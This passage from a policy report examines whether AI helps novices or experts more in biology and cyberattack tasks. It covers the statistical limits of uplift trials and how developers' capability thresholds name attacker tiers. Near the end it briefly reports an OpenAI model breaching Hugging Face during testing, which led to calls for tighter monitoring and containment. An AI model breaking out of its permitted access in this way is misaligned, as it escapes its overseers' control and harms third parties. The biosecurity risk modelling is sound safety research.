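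| Anthropic's crop exercises | General and specialist biologists writing plans | Mythos 5 and 5.1, 2026 | Unknown, though both groups scored similarly with AI | Graders' ratings | Same AI, but nobody worked without it |
| Wan and colleagues | Meta employees on attack exercises | Llama 3, 2024 | Novices 22% more, experts 6% fewer | Phases completed | Same AI, but everyone worked without it first |
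| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical people on attack exercises | Chatbots, 2025 | Novices 18, technical people 5 | Percentage points completing the easiest chain | Yes, randomised |
| Hack The Box | Teams in a hacking competition | Agents, late 2025 | All teams 3.2 times, top 5% 1.69 times | Share of challenges solved | No, teams chose whether to use AI |

Only the trials at Alibaba, in Kenya, at Microsoft and at RAND randomly gave the same AI to people of different skill levels and compared each group with similar people who had no AI. The Alibaba and Kenyan results are the clearest, but they point in opposite directions. The main Microsoft and RAND estimates favour less experienced people, but in both trials the difference could be due to chance.

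None of the biology studies in the table meets that standard. The AI also ranges from a 2020 autocomplete-style model to a 2026 frontier model, and no two studies differ in only one respect. It is therefore easier to find evidence against an explanation in the table than to confirm one.

### Knowledge the user lacks

The support assistant suggested what good workers would have written, which was new to beginners but familiar to the best workers. This is the simplest explanation of skill-levelling. It also fits the laboratory trial. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often didn't for assembling DNA, and AI users led in the first task but not the second.

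Giving novices knowledge they lack doesn't always improve their results, because it helps only if not having it was holding them back. In the Kenyan experiment, low performers received as much advice as high performers and probably knew less of it already, yet their businesses did worse.

### Room to improve

Users with more room to improve can gain more from AI, but having that room does not make a large gain likely. METR's experienced developers had little to gain from suggestions about their own code, and AI slowed them down. The laboratory novices had far more room to improve, but those who used AI completed the core tasks no more often than those who didn't.

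Qualifications are a poor guide to how much room someone has to improve. Without AI, the PhD biologists in Anthropic's study made roughly 12 of 18 possible critical failures, because the procedure was difficult and outside their specialty. Researchers are more likely to find a large gain when they give experts this kind of task than when they study experts' routine work.

### Spotting the model's errors

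*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the laboratory trial, suggests that undetected errors held novices back more than the original figures implied. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for assembling DNA as having requested the right ones. The reanalysis used people's laboratory notebooks to check which materials they then used. Many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method.

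That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did, about twice the 21% success rate of the original 56. The people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled with their hands, so the others might not have reached 41% with better advice. But choosing the pieces required no manual skill, and a trained biologist could have checked the choice on a computer.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts' ability to judge such answers may explain why AI has sped up trained researchers in other projects.

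However, expertise did not protect the BCG consultants from GPT-4's wrong answer on the brand case. In the digital biology trial, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

### Skill in using AI

METR points out that trials like the laboratory one measure the combination of a model's ability and people's ability to use it. In Anand and Idan's study of learning, skill with the model predicted who gained and prior knowledge did not, which fits the idea that people's ability to use a model matters.

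The laboratory trial offers little support for this. Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, but heavier users were not detectably better at growing cells. Earlier experience with language models did not clearly change AI's effect either. If experience made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 12% of the time. All participants took a course on using AI beforehand, which may have reduced the differences between them.

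People with the same tools can differ greatly in how much they use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The heaviest users were also increasing their use faster. Heavier use does not show that they were more skilled or achieved more, since some projects need more computing.

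Using newer models may take less skill at writing prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A novice who asks a vague question today may get an answer that used to require a carefully written prompt.

### How much of the work the model does

User skill should matter less when the user does less of the task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an expert gets each one right 95% of the time and a novice 70%. If the steps are independent, the expert completes the task 60% of the time and the novice 3%. If an agent takes over eight of the steps and gets each right 97% of the time, the expert completes it 71% of the time and the novice 38%. If the agent does all ten, both complete it 74% of the time.

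Skill can still matter if the user supervises the agent. An expert who catches and repairs half of the agent's errors would raise the success rate from 74% to 87%, while a novice who catches none would stay at 74%.

RAND's retest of its cyber challenges fits this explanation best. Sperisen and colleagues gave an agent simple instructions, and it solved challenges that almost nobody with a chatbot had solved. However, Mitchell reported that agents made elite teams in Hack The Box's competition much faster and slowed weaker ones down. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because teams chose whether to use agents.

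Agents still leave people a lot of work on less tidy tasks. OpenAI estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models, so a researcher's skill would matter more for writing that code than for monitoring.

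*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a small test of scientific judgment, found a similar limit. It gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert is more likely than a novice to supply such a hint. However, the criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally good choice.

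### Where physical work sets a limit

An AI agent can run a program itself, but in an ordinary laboratory a person has to handle the samples. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report wasn't a controlled trial, so it doesn't measure how much less AI helps there.

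Automation can remove some of the handling. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents plan experiments and operate the equipment. But people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, and dealt with some equipment failures. The person requesting an experiment may need little expertise, but only because others have already supplied it. The project did not test what novices could do with the system.

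Researchers disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory experience provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard. Some trial evidence supports them. Hong and colleagues expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, but 55% managed it without AI.

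But growing cells was only one part of the work, and most of the 29 people who had chosen the right DNA and method still failed to assemble the DNA. Physical skill does limit novices, though probably less than the trial's headline result suggests.

### Sample sizes for comparing gains

Many of the differences in the table may be due to chance, because comparing two gains takes far more people than measuring one. Suppose a trial has N participants, half of them with AI, and their results have a standard deviation of σ. The overall gain is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

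√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now divide the participants into equal groups of novices and experts. The difference between their gains depends on four averages, each from only N/4 people, and its standard error is:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the difference in gains between skill levels is twice that of the overall gain. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, detecting a difference as large as the overall gain takes four times as many participants as detecting the gain itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

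For example, in a trial of 400 people with a success rate of about 50%, the standard error is 5 points for the overall gain and 10 points for the difference between novices' and experts' gains. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, so 400 people are enough to detect an overall gain of 14 points. Detecting a 14-point difference between the two groups' gains would take 1,600 people, and a 7-point difference would take 6,400.

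In RAND's cyber trial of 157 people, Aguirre and colleagues found gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants. If we again assume that the two skill groups were the same size and that about half of all participants completed the easiest chain, the average gain is 11.5 points, with a standard error of 8. The 13-point difference between the two groups' gains has a standard error of 16.

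The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −18 to 44 points, so novices could have gained much more than technical participants or much less. If three-quarters of the participants were novices, the standard error would be larger, about 18 points.

The laboratory trial has the same weakness. The AI group's 13.5-point lead in growing cells had a standard error of about 8 points. If researchers split the trial's 153 participants into equal halves by biology experience, one half would have to gain about 43 points more from AI than the other for the trial to detect the difference reliably. Hong and colleagues used the full range of experience scores, which can detect smaller differences, but their failure to find one is still weak evidence that none exists.

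### Regression to the mean

Sorting people by their score on a test can make AI seem to help low scorers more, even when it helps everyone equally. The lowest scorers tend to have had bad luck on that test and the highest scorers good luck, so both groups' later scores tend to move toward the average with or without AI.

Suppose the average score on a pre-test is 50. The lower half averages 40 and the upper half 60, and luck accounts for half of each group's distance from the average. On a second test of equal difficulty, we would expect the lower half to average 45 and the upper half 55. If AI adds 10 points to everyone's score, they average 55 and 65 instead.

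| | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test | 40 | 60 |
| Second test without AI | 45 | 55 |
| Second test with AI | 55 | 65 |
| Apparent gain over the pre-test | 15 (38%) | 5 (8%) |
| Gain over the control group | 10 | 10 |

A comparison with the pre-test suggests that AI helped the lower half three times as much as the upper half. The BCG gains come from this kind of comparison.

Researchers can solve this problem by sorting a control group by the same pre-test. Its low scorers gain the same 5 points through luck alone, and its high scorers lose 5. Subtracting these changes from those in the matching halves of the AI group leaves the true gain of 10 points in each half.

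Sorting by a noisy test also makes the two halves look further apart in skill than they are, and a control group cannot correct this. In the example, the halves differ by 20 points on the pre-test but by only 10 in actual skill. If AI's benefit depends on skill, comparing them will understate how strongly. A longer pre-test, or an average of several, would separate the halves better.

### Problems that practitioners describe

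In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people about uplift studies they had run or were running. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If a study of 110 people measured success or failure in two equal-sized groups with different skill levels, it could reliably detect a difference between the groups' gains only if that difference was at least about 53 percentage points.

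Cost affects which skill levels researchers study. One interviewee recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Substitutions like this leave the least evidence about experts. People also get better at using AI over time, so a result can become outdated even if the model stays the same.

Developers can change a model during a study without telling the researchers. An interviewee working on a cyber study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. If everyone gets the change at once, the comparison between people with and without AI remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. The laboratory trial measured such a system, because its AI group received GPT-5 partway through. If researchers tested novices one month and experts the next, they could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of expertise.

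People in the control group can learn tips from someone in the AI group, even if they never open a chatbot. Some of the difference between novices' and experts' gains may also come from their expectations, if novices expect more from AI than experts do.

Interviewees also doubted how much we can learn about real attacks from a trial. One worried that the computer systems in a cyber study were not realistic enough. Another pointed out that researchers have to pick a few routes to harm, so finding no uplift on one doesn't rule it out on others. AI companies often leave basic details out of their reports, such as whether participants had a day or a week.

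Results are also hard to compare over time. Researchers can rerun an automated test on a new model, but an uplift study needs new participants. If each study compares people using a new model with a control group using their existing tools, every gain may look small even though the total change over several years is large.

The interviewees suggested sharing tasks between studies, getting developers to keep model versions fixed, and measuring people's AI skill before assigning them to groups. They also suggested using gradual product launches for research, like the one that made the customer support study possible.

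A newer design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI, a requirement that had put developers off METR's second trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, so it cannot replace a comparison with no AI.

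### The missing trials

The most important missing study is a controlled trial of experts in a physical laboratory. In February 2026, a member of the existing laboratory trial's team argued in a post for METR that researchers should start piloting studies of expert uplift immediately. As of the end of November 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial.

The simplest approach would be to repeat the 2025 tasks with trained biologists, but many biologists could probably complete those tasks without AI. An established procedure that they had never performed would be more informative, because graders would know what success looked like and the biologists would still have room to improve. The post also notes that work that could be used for harm needs closer oversight when the participants are experts. Adding another AI model would be relatively easy, because most of the cost of a trial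 is fixed.

Nobody appears to have repeated the novice trial with 2026 models either. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that such a trial could show a larger benefit, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. They base this on chat records and tests of the models, but people might still fail at the physical steps.

In cybersecurity, researchers have not yet run a proper trial of novices using current agents, or compared them with professional hackers under the same conditions.

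Even for written biology tasks, no current study compares novices, technical non-specialists and experts who all use the same model. The closest is OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4o. A new trial would need six groups, one with AI and one without at each skill level. If success rates were near 50%, each group would need about 200 people to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference between the gains from AI at any two skill levels. The trial would therefore need roughly 400 experts.

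## The actor tiers that thresholds name

AI companies and lawmakers have had to write capability thresholds without knowing whether novices or experts gain more from AI. Most of their thresholds for biological weapons specify who receives the help, while those for cyberattacks mostly specify what the model can do, regardless of who uses it.

### The wording in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help non-specialists with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

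A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programs. The specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

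OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the Critical level to classify its GPT-6 Astra model.

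The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names actors with low to medium resources in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no attacker in its cyber threshold.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, including by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon. The phrase describes the quality of the help but doesn't specify who receives it, so it could apply to help given to a student or a professional weapons scientist. The recipient's skill may still matter indirectly, because expert-level advice might contribute little to an expert's work.

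| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them obtain and use a known weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replace the rare specialist needed for a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, High in biology | People with a basic relevant background | Help them create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology | An expert, or nobody | Enable a novel threat, or do all the work itself |
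| OpenAI, High in cyber | Not specified | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Not specified | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
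| California's SB 53, weapons | Not specified | Give expert-level assistance |

### The gap between the tiers

CB-1 covers someone with a science degree who wants a known type of weapon, while CB-2 covers a well-funded team that wants a novel one. OpenAI's biology levels also change the attacker and the weapon together, so neither framework has a level for experts who want a known weapon.

Suppose AI cuts the time a trained team needs to make a known weapon from two years to one. Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 covers this case, because the team has more than the basic training CB-1 describes and the weapon is not novel, as CB-2 requires. OpenAI's Critical level would apply only if the model could do the whole job itself. There is no similar gap for a beginner making a novel weapon, because a model that made this possible could presumably do the same for a well-resourced team.

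The gap matters less if the model also helps people with basic training, because it would then reach CB-1 and filters that block dangerous requests would apply to experts too. But in Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5, people with more scientific expertise benefited more from the model, so a future model might help experts a great deal before it helped people with basic training enough to reach CB-1.

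CB-1 safeguards are also designed for less capable attackers. At CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against misuse by individuals and fairly small teams, and against opportunistic theft of the model. At CB-2, it recommends protection that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to defeat. An expert group seeking a known weapon might have the resources to steal a model with only CB-1 protection.

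In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview would give limited help to groups unable to develop novel weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up groups that already had the expertise.

### What counts as significant help

At the time, CB-2 was worded differently and covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic saw a problem with this wording because, on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help by making people more productive in general.

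Anthropic compared the model's help with continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said that general productivity was not the risk it had in mind. It reasoned that a model reaches CB-1 only if it can give the kind of guidance a typical expert could, so the two thresholds would mean the same thing if that ability were also enough for CB-2.

The choice of standard can change whether a model crosses the threshold. In a hypothetical project with 20 consecutive steps, ordinary specialists can do 19 of them in a month each, but only a world-leading expert can do the last. An AI model that halves the time for the 19 ordinary steps saves nine and a half months, which is significant help on a literal reading. By Anthropic's standard, the model has not crossed the threshold because a team without the expert still can't finish, even though a team that already has the expert will finish that much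 sooner.

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 on 26 May 2026. To reach the threshold, a model must now be able to substitute for scarce experts. The old wording required only significant help, which is easier to provide. But the weapon now needs to be only as harmful as COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far more harmful. The attacker described has also changed since March 2025, when the threshold concerned help to moderately resourced state programs. A "below CB-2" result from April 2026 therefore does not mean the same thing as one from June.

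The amount of help also depends on what people could do without the model. In CB-2, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. For High capability in biology, OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes "significant uplift" as giving a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

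Suppose a project takes ten months with 2023 tools, six with a rival company's current model and five with a new model. The new model saves five months compared with 2023, but only one month compared with what is already available. A series of small improvements can eventually cross the threshold if developers measure from a fixed baseline, but each improvement may look too small to count if they compare every model with its latest rivals.

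### The decision on Mythos 5

Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, two weeks after the new wording took effect. Anthropic judged that the model was close to the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it. It also said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It believed Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

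These conclusions are consistent under the new wording, because a model can speed up a team without replacing the specialist it needs. They would be hard to reconcile under a literal reading of the old wording, which counted significant help to expert-backed teams. Anthropic changed the threshold shortly before a close decision, which may look convenient, but it had already used the stricter standard in April and said that it would probably revise the text.

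Part of the evidence for crossing CB-2 came from the crop exercise in which two generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Expert reviewers also called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had tested, and several said it did work they would otherwise have hired a specialist consultant to do.

Automated tests supported the same conclusion. In one, models predicted which modified versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Most of the other models did worse when given training data that could mislead them, but Mythos 5 stayed accurate, which Anthropic interpreted as a sign of better scientific judgment. In a test with RNA sequences, its average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of 57 people recruited from the top of the field. Anthropic describes the RNA test as a necessary but insufficient indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences,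 an early step in many possible threats.

Mythos 5 rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and its strategic judgment was poor. These two weaknesses counted most against its crossing the threshold. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because models tend to do worse in real work and because getting the best from them still takes scientific expertise and skill with AI.

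Anthropic thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. CB-2 requires more, because the team has to get from design to deployment without the specialist. A model could therefore replace an expert at several difficult stages and still fall below the threshold because it could not do so at one other stage. Anthropic had not tested the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it could not tell directly whether they would work.

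Anthropic treated uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. It was not fully confident that Mythos 5 met CB-1, but it applied CB-1 safeguards anyway and said it would need compelling evidence to do otherwise. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, despite considerable doubt. A reader who assumes both decisions used the same standard of proof would think the model was more clearly below CB-2 than Anthropic claimed.

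The company nevertheless added safeguards aimed at novel weapons. It released Fable 5, the version for general use, with filters that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, and it planned to give vetted biologists access to Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic changed the filters so that they redirected about 85% fewer questions in its tests. Fable 5 still sent requests in areas such as virology and toxicology to the weaker model.

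The main remaining concern was a state with the skill and resources to get around these controls. Anthropic thought such a state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biology capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model, but did not believe states were making this a priority. State weapons programs probably already employ experts, so speed might account for much of their gain, and CB-2 does not count speed.

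### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defines its Critical level for cyber by what a model can do, without specifying a type of attacker. A model with suitable tools qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It cited expert assessments and internal evaluations showing significant advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to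 test the model before deployment.

On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. *Path to Astra* describes the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

That description allows occasional guidance, whereas the framework's wording refers to a model working without human intervention. The difference matters for novices, who could use a model that needs no help but might get stuck with one that needs an expert's hint. The best agent in the student hacking competition sometimes needed such a hint.

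Testers can apply the Critical definition without an uplift trial by giving the model tools and a protected system and seeing what it does. This avoids having to recruit enough experts, but it does not measure how much skill someone needs to obtain access, choose a target and supervise the attack.

The cyber levels can also miss some of the help AI gives skilled attackers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High level requires automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it can automate their work. A model that made professionals five times as productive but still needed their direction could fall below the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk more broadly, including both lowering barriers for malicious actors and increasing the impact of attacks. This description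 could cover help to novices or experts, but it defines a category of risk, not a level of capability.

The same commentary called the Critical level "extremely high". OpenAI placed Astra there less than 17 months after publishing the framework.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking ability, but said the policy did not require this.

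A threshold that names no attacker can also cover a model that causes harm without anyone directing it to attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra and the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by another OpenAI model during testing had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment during training. The danger in that breach did not come from the user's expertise.

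## Which actor tier a threshold should target

Uplift trials alone cannot show which attackers a threshold should guard against. The harm that AI adds through a tier also depends on how many people are in it, how many of them would attack, and how much damage a successful attack would do. A simple model multiplies these factors together:

added expected harm = people in the tier × share who would attack × rise in their chance of success × harm per success

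A trial provides evidence only about how much AI raises the chance of success. Even that evidence is indirect, because participants do a harmless task, while a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid the police and carry out the attack. Estimates of the other factors have to come from sources such as education statistics, records of past plots and studies of natural epidemics.

### How intent and harm change the ranking

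Suppose a country roughly the size of the United States has 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have a biology PhD, and one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could. With these illustrative figures, there would be 300 potential attackers among the general public, treated here as novices, and 0.2 among the experts, so novice attackers would outnumber expert ones by 1,500 to 1.

If AI raises the experts' chance of success by 30 percentage points, it adds 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 expected successes. Raising the novices' chance by 0.02 percentage points adds the same number (300 × 0.0002 = 0.06). If intent and harm are equal across the two groups, any larger novice gain outweighs the experts' gain.

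No trial could detect such a small gain. If 1% of novices succeeded without AI, a trial would need about 4 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.02%. So a trial can find no benefit for novices even when there is a small one that matters more than a large benefit for experts.

But experts may be more likely to attack, or do more damage when they succeed. The table shows how many points novices would then have to gain to add as much risk as the experts' 30-point gain.

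| Experts compared with novices | Novice gain that adds equal harm |
|---|---|
| Same intent, same harm | 0.02 points |
| 10 times as likely to attack | 0.2 points |
| 100 times as likely to attack | 2 points |
| 100 times as likely to attack, 10 times the harm | 20 points |

If both groups gained 30 points, experts would add more harm than novices only if their intent multiplied by their harm per success were more than 1,500 times the same product for novices.

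The ranking can also reverse when novices have almost no chance of success. If AI raises their chance tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, they gain only 0.0009 percentage points. Even if intent and harm per success were the same in both groups, the experts' 30-point gain would add about 22 times as much harm. And if one step stops every novice, with or without AI, then AI adds no harm through novices, however many there are.

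### The case for guarding against novices

The best argument for a novice threshold is that lack of skill now protects us from almost everyone. In the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people have historically learned almost by apprenticeship. Someone can have the recipe for a soufflé and still be unable to bake one. If AI could train people the way a master trains an apprentice, it would remove a barrier that holds back hundreds of millions of people.

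AI has less of a barrier to remove for experts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites an assessment by 12 specialists of who could already make a dangerous virus. The specialists gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance and novices 0% to 5%. On those figures, AI could raise a skilled person's chance by at most 45 percentage points. This is partly why Righetti concentrates on less skilled attackers.

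A small profession is also easier to monitor, because employers can vet the people who work with dangerous materials, while vetting every chatbot user is impossible.

The weakness of this argument is that novices, who have a lot to gain from AI, may still gain little. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI did not help more of them finish the core tasks. The trial could have missed a gain of a fraction of a point, but it is not evidence of one. Nobody has measured such a gain, so multiplying it by 300 million people gives a total that depends almost entirely on how large we guess the gain to be.

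### Early warning and past attackers

Supporters of an expert threshold argue that trained people can use a new capability before novices can, because they know what to ask and can reject a bad answer. A model can therefore be useful to them while it still makes mistakes that would defeat a beginner. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, experts may have had the same help for months or years. A developer could release several dangerous models while waiting for that result.

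The best-known biological attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States, was an anthrax researcher.

Of these cases, only Aum Shinrikyo clearly supports the idea that AI would make trained attackers more dangerous. If Ivins sent the letters, he already had the skill he needed, and a chatbot might have added little. Aum Shinrikyo had money and educated members but still failed to make a working biological weapon. By Righetti's account, it spent the equivalent of about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction and tried several times to produce biological agents before turning to the nerve gas sarin. A group like that might have benefited a great deal from AI help in finding its mistakes.

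Someone who favours a novice threshold could reply that past attackers were trained because untrained people had no realistic chance. The record of past attacks shows who could attempt one without AI, so it is a poor guide to who might attempt one with it. The record is still a reason to doubt that experts and novices are equally likely to attack. If one person in a million in both groups had the intent, there would be about an 80% chance that a country with 200,000 biology PhDs had no expert with that intent.

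The early-warning argument also depends on experts gaining before novices do. This is plausible when people have to catch a model's errors, but less so when the model supplies something experts already know. In customer support, the AI assistant helped the weakest workers most and the best hardly at all, so a test on only the best workers would have given little warning of how much it could help everyone else.

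Even if experts do gain first, a developer could treat expert uplift as a warning rather than as the threshold. A large gain among experts could trigger a new novice trial, for example, while the strictest safeguards still depended on the novice result. This would avoid restricting a model merely because it makes biologists more productive, which is one of the main benefits of AI. But expert attackers would have the model's help for a period before the safeguards were in place, so this approach makes sense only if that period is short or few experts would attack.

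### How many steps AI removes

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many attackers with few resources or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an attacker must complete a series of steps between forming an intention and causing harm. Powerful attackers are rare but more likely to succeed at each step.

According to *Who Should We Fear More*, when an attack requires many steps, the perpetrator is likely to be powerful, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. This is because a small advantage at each step compounds into an enormous one over a long chain. As the number of steps falls, that overall advantage shrinks, and weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

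As a simplified example, suppose there are 1,000 weak attackers for every strong one. A strong attacker has a 90% chance of completing each step, a weak one has a 50% chance, and the steps are independent.

| Steps left for the attacker | Expected successes from one strong attacker | Expected successes from 1,000 weak attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
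| 5 | 0.59 | 31 |

The strong attacker is more dangerous than all the weak attackers combined only if attackers must complete at least 12 steps themselves. If AI takes over the first five of the 20 steps, expected successes rise by 0.08 for the strong attacker and by 0.03 for the weak attackers combined. If it takes over the next five as well, they rise by a further 0.14 and 0.95, respectively.

On these assumptions, the early-warning argument and the numbers argument are both right, but at different times. The first improvements in AI mainly help skilled people, while later ones create a much larger danger by helping everyone else. A developer that tested only experts would have seen their success rate climb steadily, from 12% to 21% to 35%, with no sign that total danger was about to rise much faster.

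Real steps vary in difficulty, though, and novices would remain stuck if AI removed only the easy ones.

Montague (2023) reads Sandberg and Nelson's paper as arguing that disgruntled students and amateur biologists, as a class, pose most of the danger. That matches the paper's result for short chains but not for long ones. Montague believes a high-consequence weapon still takes a sizeable research programme, so he recommends using intelligence agencies to look for the traces such a programme leaves. If he is right, organised groups are the most important tier for that kind of weapon, and a novice threshold would miss them.

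Cyberattacks may already require few steps from the human. Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent could solve the harder exercises that nearly everyone in RAND's chatbot trial had failed. If novices can run such an agent, their chance of success on these exercises went from almost nothing to very high, with no stage in between when a trial would have shown moderate uplift. The more technical participants had been stuck too, so testing them would have given no earlier warning.

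That jump is also a reason not to wait for novice trials in cybersecurity, since a model could become dangerous between trials. But Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be helping defenders, which their exercises did not measure. Better defences would lower attackers' success rate at every skill level.

### The case for technical non-specialists

People with a science or engineering degree know enough to follow technical advice and notice some mistakes, and they far outnumber specialists. Anthropic and OpenAI already name this tier in their lower biological thresholds.

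Righetti provides the most detailed estimates for comparing actor tiers. He considers individuals and groups of up to five people who might try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and developers have added no safeguards.

| Estimates for the world, now → with AI | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
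|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per 100 years | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.16 → 3.4 | 0.05 → 1.0 |

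The last row is the product of the others. Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught, but his calculation treats it as the share who succeed. He assumes that one attack in five would cause an epidemic, which puts the annual chance of one at roughly 0.15% now and 1% with AI.

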